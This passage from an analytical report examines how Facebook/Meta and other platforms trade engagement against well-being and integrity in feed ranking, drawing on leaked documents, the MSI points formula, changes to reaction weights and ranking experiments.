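- The well-being logic treats users as people with psychological and physical needs and relies on experiments and satisfaction surveys.

The researchers conclude that engagement usually takes priority over other goals inside Meta. One leaked document about a proposed safeguard includes the line "We wouldn't launch if there was a material trade-off with MSI", the points-based engagement metric. In their view, Meta's public commitments to debate and well-being help protect its reputation while its decisions favour engagement. Organisational sociologists call this gap between public commitments and internal practice decoupling. Volichenko testified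 that he had been told the well-being team existed primarily to protect Meta in upcoming lawsuits, which fits this idea. But the researchers also think hiring people to pursue other goals can create opportunities for change.

Two of the study's examples complicate the claim that engagement dominates. Instagram gave users the option to hide like counts, although its tests had not found that hiding them improved teenagers' experience. Participants in an internal discussion noted that press and parents would take the launch as a sign that Instagram "cares about its users". In 2023 Mosseri said that Threads, Meta's competitor to X, would not encourage politics and hard news, because any extra engagement or revenue was not worth the scrutiny and risk. Reputation seems to have mattered more than engagement in the Threads decision, much as it did when the policy team blocked the changes to group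 recommendations.

The study is better evidence of what Meta's goals are than of how often each one prevails. Public statements show how a company wants others to see it. Many of the leaked documents came from the whistleblower Frances Haugen, and disputes that the integrity team won easily are less likely to appear among them. The researchers had no access to Meta's internal process and acknowledge that little is known about it. They describe a few decisions in which engagement won but give no count of launches to show whether these were typical.

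### Evidence from other companies

Leaks and lawsuits have revealed far more about Meta than about its competitors. The same researchers found all three logics in the public material of TikTok, Reddit and X, with differences in emphasis. TikTok talks more about well-being, and X says it puts free expression ahead of "even our own profits", but these statements don't show what happens in either company's launch reviews.

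Meta is not the only company that uses online experiments to decide launches. *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (2019) drew on representatives of 13 organisations, including Google, LinkedIn and Twitter, and describes such experiments as ubiquitous. Any company that decides launches this way will find frequent actions easier to measure than rare harms, whatever its leaders want.

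Authority to make exceptions to the usual ranking formula varies more. After Facebook changed its engagement weights for political posts, two other companies at the workshop said they also used modified ranking for civic and health content. So someone at each of those companies could override the formula on sensitive subjects.

YouTube accepted a short-run loss when it lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the holdout group. A launch rule that rejected any loss of watch time after two or three weeks would have ended the experiment too early, so somebody needed the authority to wait.

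Unlike Facebook, Twitter had separate reporting lines for the people who wrote its content rules and the people who dealt with governments, according to a commenter on Cunningham's post. This shows that such a separation is feasible, but nobody has published a comparison of the decisions the two companies made.

### The companies' reply

Meta denies that engagement determines how it evaluates its staff. After a Senate hearing in April 2021, Senator Coons asked the company to list the metrics it used to set product teams' goals for performance and pay, particularly for the News Feed team. Tristan Harris, a critic of the industry, had testified that Facebook relied on the number of sessions and growth in seven-day active users.

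Meta's reply, dated February 2023, describes a "holistic" process that does not depend on any single goal or metric. Meta said that employees who work on the apps have goals for safety, security, engagement and the prevalence of objectionable content, and that it would not consider an organisation successful if its changes increased problematic content as well as engagement. It also said that 40,000 people worked on safety and security, and that it placed integrity teams inside product groups to advise during development.

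If Meta applied that standard strictly, the invented proposal to raise the reply weight would count as a failure once the holdout showed higher prevalence. But the company did not list the metrics. When Coons asked whether Harris was right, Meta referred him to the same general answer. He also asked how it resolved tensions between topline and integrity metrics, and who made those decisions. Meta replied that it aimed to build the best app over the long term and that safety was an important part of that, but it did not name a person or a rule. A holistic process gives managers more discretion than a fixed formula would, so it is more important to know who they are and what they are accountable for.

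Mosseri argued that no single feature shows how a company treats safety. He told the court that there are "no silver bullets" and that Instagram has to do many things that add up. He also pointed out that only about one person in 50 posts a photo or video to Instagram on a given day, so a low rate of use does not make a feature worthless. This is a fair objection to judging Instagram by Take a Break alone, but it doesn't answer Volichenko's complaint that the company had turned down a known way to increase the feature's use.

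A more basic objection is that team goals may only reflect what executives already want. If the chief executive prefers engagement, moving the integrity team to a different part of the company will achieve little. But Cunningham thinks leaders care more about retention than their teams' targets suggest, so the targets may not match what executives want. To tell the two explanations apart, a company would have to change its teams' goals or reporting lines while keeping the same leaders and business model, then compare the launches it approved.

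The Take a Break reminder comes closer to showing what happens when outside pressure changes. In late 2024, with Mosseri still in charge, Instagram turned it on by default for teenagers as part of its new teen accounts. The lawyer for the states noted that the states had sued Meta the year before. Fogu credited the accounts to his team's presentation. Both could be right, since a lawsuit can make managers more willing to accept a proposal their own staff have already made.

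## Facebook's disputes over what its feed should reward, 2017 to 2021

Most of what outsiders know about such decisions comes from Facebook. Frances Haugen, a former member of the company's civic integrity team, shared more than 1,300 internal documents, according to *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself* by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues. Some of these cover a long argument over how much weight comments, reshares and angry reactions should have in the feed.

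Among the documents, a launch note or a manager's account of a meeting with Mark Zuckerberg is better evidence of what Facebook did than a comment under a colleague's post. A former integrity worker warned in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that many of the documents were off-the-cuff posts by people who had no part in the decisions, and that redactions hide the writers' names and jobs. Clegg (2021), Facebook's vice president of global affairs, defended the company in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* and accused the newspaper, which first reported on the documents, of "deliberate mischaracterizations".

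### Two reasons for a new metric

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017. Original posts, such as a photo and paragraph about a dog that had died, had been declining for years, and the company had been unable to stop it. Hagey and Horwitz report in a Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, that people inside the company feared users might eventually leave altogether. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams studying the decline "never really figured out why metrics declined". Their best guess was that the feed had come to contain too much video and other professional content.

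In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the goal for Facebook's product managers would change from helping people find relevant content to getting them to interact more with friends and family. He cited research that watching passively was worse for well-being than interacting with other people, and said he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. Mosseri, the head of News Feed, wrote in *Bringing People Closer Together* that publishers and businesses might lose reach, especially if people rarely commented on their posts.

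Facebook said much less publicly about the decline as a reason. In an internal training video, an employee cited both an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video and a business interest, saying, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." The two reasons are compatible, and the second is the same argument about retention that defenders make. The documents establish that both reasons circulated inside Facebook, but not which mattered more to Zuckerberg.

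### The points

Staff had little more than a month to set the weights for the new metric, meaningful social interactions (MSI). According to Metz's CNN article *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The answers depended more on who was interacting than on the kind of interaction. Many people put a low value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the person resharing and that person's friends.

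Staff also used experiments, in which some posts got a few more likes and others a few more comments, to estimate how many more posts people would write because of the extra feedback. The weights therefore depended partly on what encouraged people to post. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the non-profit Data & Society, objected that the surveys did not seem to cover the content of posts or comments.

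In the first half of 2018, Facebook gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. A comment was significant if it had at least five different words or similar units of text. Metz reports 15 points for replying to an event invitation, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30 for an RSVP. Facebook then adjusted the total for how close the two people interacting were, multiplying by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

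Suppose the wedding photo from the earlier example gets all its feedback from friends, whose interactions count in full. The provocative claim about local politics appears on a public page, where strangers argue about it.

| | Points each | Wedding photo | Provocative claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 60 | 20 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 10 ("love") | 30 ("angry") |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 0 | 10 |
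| Significant comments | 30 | 8 | 40 |
| Total points | | 350 | 1,420 |
| Adjustment for closeness | | × 1 | × 0.3 |
| MSI | | 350 | 426 |

The claim still ranks first after losing 70% of its points because they came from strangers. Comments provide 85% of its total, and the formula gives a five-word insult as many points as a five-word message of congratulations. The feed ranked posts by predicted interactions, but accurate predictions would still put the claim first.

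A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already considered likes, comments and shares. She also said the company had run three tests of it at different strengths before launch.

### Higher use and lower ratings

MSI mostly worked by the company's own measures of use. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz describes a research note from November 2019 that reported increases in both revenue and time spent looking at the feed. The two accounts of time could both be right if people spent longer in the feed and less time elsewhere on Facebook, but neither article explains the difference.

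The gains from ranking by meaningful social interactions (MSI) were uneven. In April 2018 the company found that ranking by MSI was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it was mixing MSI with more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that raising MSI was "no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions".

Users were less pleased than one would guess from the activity figures. Facebook surveyed them repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt the quality of their feeds had fallen. They found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances, but according to Hagey and Horwitz, the emphasis on comments and reshares outweighed that benefit.

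The launch supports the defenders' claim that a company will replace a target when it fears losing users. The surveys support the critics, because daily use rose while many people thought the feed had got worse. But Hagey and Horwitz give no figures for the surveys, and ratings can fall over a summer for reasons unrelated to ranking.

MSI could also obstruct the purpose Facebook had adopted it for. One researcher tried turning off automatic video playback in the feed to encourage people to write original posts. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* that the researcher thought the change might be good for well-being but "difficult" to make everywhere, because it immediately lowered MSI and shortened sessions.

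### How publishers and parties responded

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that divisive posts were doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the commenters were criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed struggled to find an audience for its posts on news, self-care and animals. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

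BuzzFeed had a stake in this, since its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's own staff found something similar. In November 2018 a researcher reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. The researcher expected some publishers to exploit this. If the analysis was a simple correlation, part of the pattern may exist only because stories with more readers get more complaints.

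Political parties told Facebook that they had already adapted their posts to its new ranking. In an internal report of April 2019, two researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had taken its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said they had learned that "harsh attacks on their opponents net the highest engagement". The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

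The report is good evidence of what the parties said, but weaker evidence of what they did. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own output, and a party has reason to blame an algorithm for its negative campaigning. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, told Hagey and Horwitz that his political videos began performing worse in mid-2017, months before MSI. Insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan separatism in late 2017, but the clashes could explain much of the increase.

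In 2019 a Facebook researcher created a test account called "Carol", which followed Donald Trump, Melania Trump and Fox News. According to CBS News' *Internal Facebook documents detail how misinformation spreads to users*, the account received a recommendation for QAnon, a conspiracy movement, in less than a week. In the House January 6th Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021), Haugen went further than the parties to the dispute, saying that Facebook would keep producing such results while meaningful social interactions (MSI) was a core part of the ranking. The test can't establish that, because the researcher didn't compare the account with one whose feed used different weights. Facebook replied that the test was a study of one hypothetical user and had helped inform its decision to ban QAnon.

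Facebook generally answered that ranking did not cause political division. In *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, an internal memo from autumn 2021, it told staff that polarisation in the United States had been rising for decades before social media and had fallen in some countries with heavy social media use. The company also conceded that MSI made users more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" or an old classmate with extreme views. Even if Facebook is right about society as a whole, political parties could still have responded to the ranking by changing what they posted.

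### Predicted resharing

Facebook's researchers concluded that the weight the feed's ranking gave to reshared material was a large part of the problem. "Misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares," they wrote in internal memos. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author.

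Later proposals focused on downstream MSI, the predicted engagement further along a chain of reshares. Cunningham discussed this measure in his note on de-amplification. In early tests, reducing it for civic and health posts slowed the spread of false content. Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020, and Cameron and colleagues list the launch note among the documents they published.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on false and divisive content, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other topics. In an April 2020 memo after the meeting, she told colleagues that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". He was willing to test the idea but would not launch it if there was a "material tradeoff with MSI impact". The Stanford and Northeastern researchers later quoted this condition.

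The condition was harder to meet than it sounds because every comment and reshare along the chain earned MSI points. A change that stopped false posts from spreading would therefore tend to lower MSI, the metric Facebook used to judge the change, even if no user opened the app less often. A limit on lost daily users would have been a fairer test of whether people minded the change.

Haugen told the Senate that Zuckerberg "chose to not remove downstream MSI in April of 2020", as Good Morning America reported. Her statement fits Stepanov's account of the wider proposal, but Facebook did remove downstream MSI for civic and health posts, and was already making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had an integrity team to track down those exploits.

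The chief executive's refusal supports the view that authority settles these disputes more clearly than any other decision in the leaked documents. The integrity team had test results, but he decided how much MSI the company would give up for a given reduction in false content. The evidence for his reasoning comes from one manager's record of one meeting, though she had good reason to report it accurately because her colleagues had to act on it.

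Some of the integrity team's work failed by accident. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article, reports that Facebook could demote a harmful post by halving its score. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Halving a score of a billion leaves 500 million, which still puts the post at the top of the feed. An employee described "civic demotions not working" as a "scary thought."

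### The angry reaction

From 2017 Facebook counted an emoji reaction as five likes. Choosing an emoji takes slightly more effort than tapping "like", so staff saw it as a sign that the post had made a stronger impression. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the Post for singling out anger, since the same weight applied to "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad". The criticism is fair about motive, because Facebook did not set out to reward anger, but its formula did not distinguish anger from love. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to tap "angry" on things they disliked, which would have made Facebook show similar posts more often.

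In 2018 Facebook cut the weight of each reaction to that of four likes. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. A proposal to count some reactions as a single like or as nothing circulated from July 2019. Another proposal, from late that year, would have kept "love" and "sad" at four likes.

Someone whom Merrill and Oremus do not name stopped the worldwide version of the proposal at the last minute. A staff member later wrote that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". The proposal had depended on senior managers accepting that different emotions could have different values. Some employees objected in defense of anger itself, not over lost engagement. One called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that posts that provoke it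 may be essential to protests against corrupt regimes.

Further research found that users disliked receiving angry reactions, whether from friends or strangers. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to one and a half likes, and that autumn it set "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two. According to a planning document that Metz quotes, communications staff were consulted for the autumn change on whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable".

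After the change, the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. The small number of angry reactions helps explain why activity did not fall. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. At one and a half points each, angry reactions supplied under 1% of the points from those three actions, although they could matter a great deal for the posts that attracted them.

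Facebook planned other changes for the same time, so the change to the angry reaction's weight may not account for all of the improvement. For instance, Facebook stopped counting single-character comments, which had each been worth 15 likes. The new reaction weights would also still leave the invented provocative claim ranked above the invented wedding photo, because of the claim's comments. With everything else at its 2018 value, the claim's score falls from 426 to 381 and the photo's from 350 to 320.

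This episode is strong evidence that engagement can mismeasure what people want. Facebook had counted a sign of displeasure as approval, and activity did not measurably fall when it corrected the mistake. The correction came more than a year after it was first proposed, because managers were uneasy about ranking emotions. Defenders can reply that the company did eventually make the correction, but that does not explain the delay.

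### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020), in The New York Times, describes a set of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)", whose results Facebook staff posted in November 2020. The company had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that users were more likely to call widely viewed posts bad. The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad and ranked those posts lower in the feed.

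The first version made objectionable posts less visible, but it also reduced sessions, meaning how often users opened Facebook. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," staff wrote in their summary. They then demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. This left more of the objectionable material in the feed than the first version had, but neither sessions nor time spent fell, and the company approved it.

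The result fits Cunningham's trade-off frontier, on which ranking slightly less for engagement barely reduces it. Roose and colleagues don't report effect sizes, so the second version may have reduced sessions by too little for the experiment to detect.

Unlike the dispute over the angry reaction, this case gives defenders of engagement some support. People came back less often when Facebook hid more of these posts. The survey also asked about a post's effect on the world, not whether the user wanted to see it. Someone can enjoy an outrageous story, want more like it and still call it bad for the world. Critics would need a different survey question to show that Facebook was giving people posts they did not want.

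The experiment also shows how a metric can lead a team to weaken its own proposal before a dispute reaches a manager. Executives watched sessions closely, and the team that designed the stronger demotion looked for a weaker one after seeing the figure. A Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, said that no change to the feed "is ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", and that the newspaper's sources had no authority over decisions. His statement does not rule out sessions as one reason among several.

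Policy executives blocked or limited two other projects, according to people who spoke to Roose and colleagues. One would have notified users who had interacted with false news, and the other would have demoted "hate bait", posts that break no rule but provoke many hateful comments, on pages as well as in groups. The sources said the executives feared the effect on right-wing users and publishers. Guy Rosen, who oversaw integrity, disputed this, saying that the notifications were less effective than hoped and that demoting pages for their comments would let hostile users damage a page by flooding it with abuse. That risk is a real weakness in the design, though other considerations may also have influenced the decision.

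### The news boost after the 2020 election

Facebook gave news publishers a "news ecosystem quality" score, based on signals about their journalism. The score normally played a minor role in ranking. Days after the US presidential election of November 2020, as false claims of fraud spread quickly, employees asked Zuckerberg to increase the score's weight, and he agreed. Staff told Roose and colleagues that CNN, The New York Times and NPR became much more visible, and that highly partisan pages such as Breitbart and Occupy Democrats became less visible.

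Facebook had rejected a similar idea in 2019, a plan to favour high-quality news, using polls of its users to judge which outlets were trustworthy. It did so to avoid complaints from "some quarters" about "perceived anti-conservative bias", according to an internal post from that August described by Cameron and colleagues.

Some employees wanted to keep what they called the "nicer news feed". Rosen said Facebook had never planned to make the changes permanent, and John Hegeman, who ran the feed, said the company would study them. In the autumn 2021 memo, the company compared its emergency measures as a whole to closing all of a town's roads because of a temporary threat. For example, its limits on live video about the election had also restricted ordinary videos unrelated to it.

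Haugen told CBS News that Facebook turned its safety measures off "as soon as the election was over". The news boost began after the vote, so her description can't apply to it. Facebook said it withdrew measures as conditions changed, kept some until February 2021 and made others permanent, such as no longer recommending political groups. After the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January, Facebook capped the weight on live video at 60, down from a previous high of 600.

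Roose and colleagues report only that the end of the news boost had an unclear effect on time spent, although it is often cited as a victory for engagement. Measuring that effect would have required a long-run test of the quality score. The decision is better evidence that authority mattered, because the score already existed and its weight changed within days once the chief executive regarded the situation as an emergency.

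### Political posts without predicted comments

In February 2021 Facebook said it would test ways of showing less political content, which by its own count made up less than 3% of what people saw (*Political Content in Feeds*, 2021). That August it said it would give less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post, and more to how likely they were to give negative feedback (Nieman Lab, 2021). Backstrom told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive topics such as politics, the downsides of engagement metrics had come to outweigh the benefits. Zuckerberg had declined to make a related change across the whole feed about 16 months before the August announcement.

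The change was larger than "less emphasis" suggests. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale* quotes an internal document, obtained by The Wall Street Journal, in which staff wrote that "we take away all weight by which we uprank a post" based on predicted comments or shares. Researchers had argued for a similar change for years. They thought it easier to defend than demoting particular views or relying on inaccurate classifiers. People used Facebook less as a result, and the company accepted the decline.

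That decision counts against the view that Facebook always puts engagement first. Use fell when Facebook ignored predicted comments, which also counts against critics' view that these predictions are no guide to what brings users back. By 2021, Facebook's leaders had become willing to give up more use to avoid political trouble.

In late 2021, Zuckerberg and the board went further, choosing the most drastic of several options and telling staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible, according to the Journal's report as excerpted by Election Law Blog. Views of news publishers that Facebook rated as high quality fell more than views of outlets users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell.

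Staff had warned that most users wanted at least as much civic content as they were getting, but were bothered by divisive and false content. The earlier change had partly addressed this by removing a reward for provoking comments, while the new one pushed down careful reporting on an election along with the quarrels about it. The share of Americans who thought Facebook was bad for politics stayed at around 60%.

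The Washington Times (2023) reported that an internal analysis described the cost of the heavy demotion as "high and inefficient". By the summer of 2022 the company had backed away from the demotion. Facebook's parent company, by then renamed Meta, said that people wanted less politics and that it had tested several approaches before choosing one that gave them the experience they wanted. In July 2022 it reduced the emphasis on comments and shares for political posts worldwide.

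## What other ranking signals do to use of the platform

People opened Facebook less often when it hid more of the posts they had called bad for the world, but they stayed as active as before when it stopped counting angry reactions. A platform therefore doesn't always lose users by ranking on something other than engagement. The result depends on the signal, and often on how long the company waits before measuring the effect.

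In nearly all of the platforms' own tests, the feed still ranks mostly by predicted engagement, and the new signal only adjusts the order. These tests can help a company decide whether to add a signal, but they can't show what would happen if it stopped ranking by predicted engagement altogether.

### Quality scores

Facebook uses many of its quality scores to demote posts that attract clicks and then disappoint. Examples are headlines that exaggerate or withhold information, posts that beg for likes, copied material, and links to "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show ads. Cunningham writes that in most cases Facebook's experiments confirmed that demoting such posts increases long-run retention. Some of the scores involve no judgement of the content. One is based on how much organic traffic a website receives, and another on the diversity of the people who engage with it.

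Facebook measured the combined effect of its quality terms by giving a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer of them. After a month, this holdout group was more active than other users by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active. The terms for clickbait and ad farms made the biggest difference. Cunningham and colleagues take the first result from a leaked document and the second from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, and they don't give the size of the two-year loss. Because the holdout group's formula lacked several terms at once, the experiment can't show whether each term increases activity in the long run.

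The reversal resembles one at YouTube. According to Goodrow, a YouTube executive quoted in a 2017 book, demoting tabloid-style videos lowered watch time at first but had raised it three months later.

The delay probably occurs because people need time to learn that a feed disappoints them. Misleading headlines get clicks immediately, but a user may click on dozens of them before opening the app less often, and habit can keep someone coming back for months after that. Short tests therefore capture the extra clicks but end before most of the departures.

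Suppose that removing the quality terms immediately raises activity by 0.45%, and that disappointed users then reduce it by 0.05% a month. An experiment would show a gain of about 0.43% after two weeks and 0.40% after a month. The gain disappears after nine months, and after two years activity is 0.75% lower than it would have been. A larger two-week experiment would measure the early gain more precisely, but it would still end long before the loss appeared.

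Few companies run tests long enough to see a long-term effect. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a platform may run thousands of short tests a year, but most platforms don't keep a holdout for longer than a quarter. In the invented example, a company with a three-month limit would still see a gain of 0.30% and would remove the quality terms. On small platforms, a holdout big enough to be useful also takes up a large share of the users available for testing new features.

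A company can avoid part of this problem by judging a quality term on something other than time. *Baseline and Incremental* (2026), on Instagram's feed ranking, describes a content-quality term that had to raise a measure of users' interest in posts from accounts they don't follow, and raised it by 0.63%. The paper also describes a term that compares the time a user will probably spend on a post with the time people usually spend on posts of similar length. This keeps long videos and albums from ranking higher merely because they take longer to view, and it raised time spent in the feed by 0.45%. A company can therefore benefit from measuring both engagement and quality better.

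### From a few survey answers to a score for every post

A platform can ask only a small fraction of its users about a small fraction of posts, so it uses their answers to train a model. Suppose it shows 100,000 people one random video each and asks whether the video was worth their time. With each answer, it stores the data it had about the user and the video, such as the predicted chance of a like, the topic, and how often other people had hidden the video. The model learns which combinations tend to go with a "yes". It can then estimate the chance of a "yes" for any user and video, including videos nobody has answered a question about.

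The estimated chance that a video is worth the user's time enters the value function like any other prediction. Two videos with the same predicted engagement might have estimates of 70% and 40%. If the survey term has a weight of 0.5, the first video scores 0.15 points higher and ranks above the second.

Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that the same one of these models could perform differently on different subjects, such as cats and politics, so they might have to collect extra survey answers where it was weak. The Knight-Georgetown Institute adds that surveys interrupt people and produce inconsistent answers, and that platforms often use them to track general sentiment but not to shape the feed.

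Predicted answers can improve what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of whether users would find a political post worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Cunningham warns that such predictions don't always help, because people often describe misinformation as informative or worth their time.

Several workshop participants said that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term use, while other models were not. The results varied with the wording of the survey and with whether the company counted views or sessions. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps retention.

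### Asking people whether they will come back

In 2026, researchers at Meta published a test that partly fills this gap. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes a survey on a personalised video feed that asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". People chose one of five answers, from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

The question appeared at random, after videos people had skipped as well as ones they had watched. The researchers collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They asked separate samples either whether a video was worth their time or whether it matched their interests, and weighted all the answers to correct for differences between people who responded and people who didn't.

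First they checked whether the question measured something new. Seven of the eight Americans they interviewed could consistently tell it apart from the other two questions. People's average answers for a given type of video correlated at 0.63 with answers about whether such videos were worth their time, and at 0.58 with answers about their interests. The overlap with likes, comments and other engagement was small.

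Bakhshi and colleagues then tried to predict whether each person would watch videos on the platform the next day. A model that used 28 days of past activity, same-day activity, and details of the user and the video was right 78% of the time. Adding the person's survey answer about returning raised this to 83%. For people with little history on the platform, accuracy rose from 73% to 76%. Answers to the other two survey questions did not significantly improve accuracy.

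This result is less useful for ranking than it may seem, because a devoted user might answer "very likely" after almost any video. The answer would then depend more on the user than on the video. A user's devotion doesn't help to rank their feed, since it raises every video's score by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged. The model's data on past activity reduce this problem but may not remove it.

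The live experiment is therefore more informative. The researchers trained a simple model to predict whether a given user would give one of the two "likely" answers or one of the two "unlikely" ones after a given video. They left out neutral answers, which had made the model less accurate. The model then adjusted the scores at the last stage of ranking:

- If the predicted chance of a "likely" answer was above 76%, the video got a fixed bonus.
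- If it was below 38%, the video got a penalty that grew with the distance below 38%.
- Otherwise, the score stayed the same.

A video at 28% therefore got twice the penalty of a video at 33%, and a video at 50% got no adjustment. Bakhshi and colleagues set the thresholds so that about 80% of the bonuses and 60% of the penalties would go to the right videos. The test ran for 14 days.

| Measure | Change | Margin of error |
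|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Communication activity | +0.052% | ±0.039 |
| Rate of likes | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Rate of skipped videos | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.53% | ±0.10 |
| Taps on "not interested" | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

These changes are given as percentage points in the paper's text but as percentages in its results table, and only percentages make sense for a count such as sessions per user. The gain in sessions is tiny, at three extra sessions for every 10,000, with a plausible range of about 0.4 to 5.6. The falls in complaints are much larger and more certain. The experiment is good evidence that a platform can show people fewer posts they dislike without losing visits in the short run, but weak evidence that doing so gains it many visits.

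Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that a two-week test can't establish long-run value. If people are slow to notice that a feed has improved, as they seem to have been at YouTube, the test understates the benefit. The wording of the question also limits the result, because people may expect to return to a feed either because they like it or because they struggle to put it down. Critics who worry about self-control would want to ask a different question.

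*SERM* (2026) reports a similar result in search, using a language model that judges how relevant results are to a query. In a test, a smaller model trained to imitate this model raised 14-day user retention by 0.036% and reduced negative feedback by 1.2%.

### Approval from people who usually disagree

Engagement ranking usually counts a like the same whoever gives it. Bridging-based ranking instead favours posts that appeal to people who normally disagree. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans would approve of one post, while 40% of each party would approve of another. With equal numbers of each, the first post has the higher average approval, 45% against 40%. A bridging ranker could score each post by the lower of its two parties' approval rates, and the second post would then win by 40% to 10%. Insults aimed at one party do badly under this rule because few people in that party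 approve of them.

Some evidence suggests that approval from a diverse audience identifies better posts. An internal Facebook study from 2020 found that comments with a politically diverse audience tended to be much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. Twitter uses the same idea in Community Notes, where users add corrections to posts. Its researchers found in 2022 that people rated notes with more diverse support as more helpful. Facebook also found that it could identify low-quality sources by looking for negative reactions from many different kinds of people. None of these findings concerns retention.

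Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, measured use directly. They recruited 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a desktop computer, and ran the experiment between September 2024 and February 2025. A control group kept the platforms' own ranking. For the other participants, a browser extension changed the feed using one of five new rankers, all of which relied on language models to some extent.

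The table shows the change in minutes of active use per day. Participants averaged about 5.5 minutes on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes constructive posts | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Promotes constructive posts and demotes toxic ones | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Swaps in political posts that challenge stereotypes | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
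| Adds news from credible sources | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Swaps in political posts with appeal to both parties | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |

The last ranker comes closest to bridging. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, rated each post from 1 to 5 on how interesting and valuable an average Republican and an average Democrat would find it. The ranker replaced political posts in the feed with others that scored at least 3 for both parties. Time on X fell by about 17%, while time on Facebook and Reddit hardly changed.

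That loss may be weak evidence about bridging on a real platform. All users' replacement posts came from the same pool, mostly posts by news outlets, civil society groups and politicians, so a user could lose a post from a favourite account and get one from a stranger. The researchers also didn't systematically check the language model's predictions about the two parties. X has records of what its users actually approve of, and could reorder posts that each user was already likely to see.

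The ranker that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones changed only the order of posts and comments. It raised time spent on X by 16% and lowered time spent on Facebook by 7%. Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms could do more good for society without hurting their business. On that reading, X could have had less toxicity and more use at the same time, but Facebook had to lose some use to reduce toxicity.

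Stray and colleagues' overall figure for X is probably a mistake. They report that all five rankers together raised time on X by 0.32 minutes a day, but this is exactly their figure for the two reordering rankers alone, and the five separate effects average only 0.13. The gain also disappeared when they excluded people who had used X for more than five minutes a week before the study, so it came from existing users. The extension also couldn't track use on phones.

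People whose feeds were made more constructive by adding news or stereotype-challenging posts reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms than the control group did. The two rankers that reordered posts did not significantly worsen people's experiences. In a Bluesky experiment described by Northwestern University (2026), limiting extreme users' influence reduced toxic posts while preserving people's enjoyment.

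### Low-quality posts and sensitive posts

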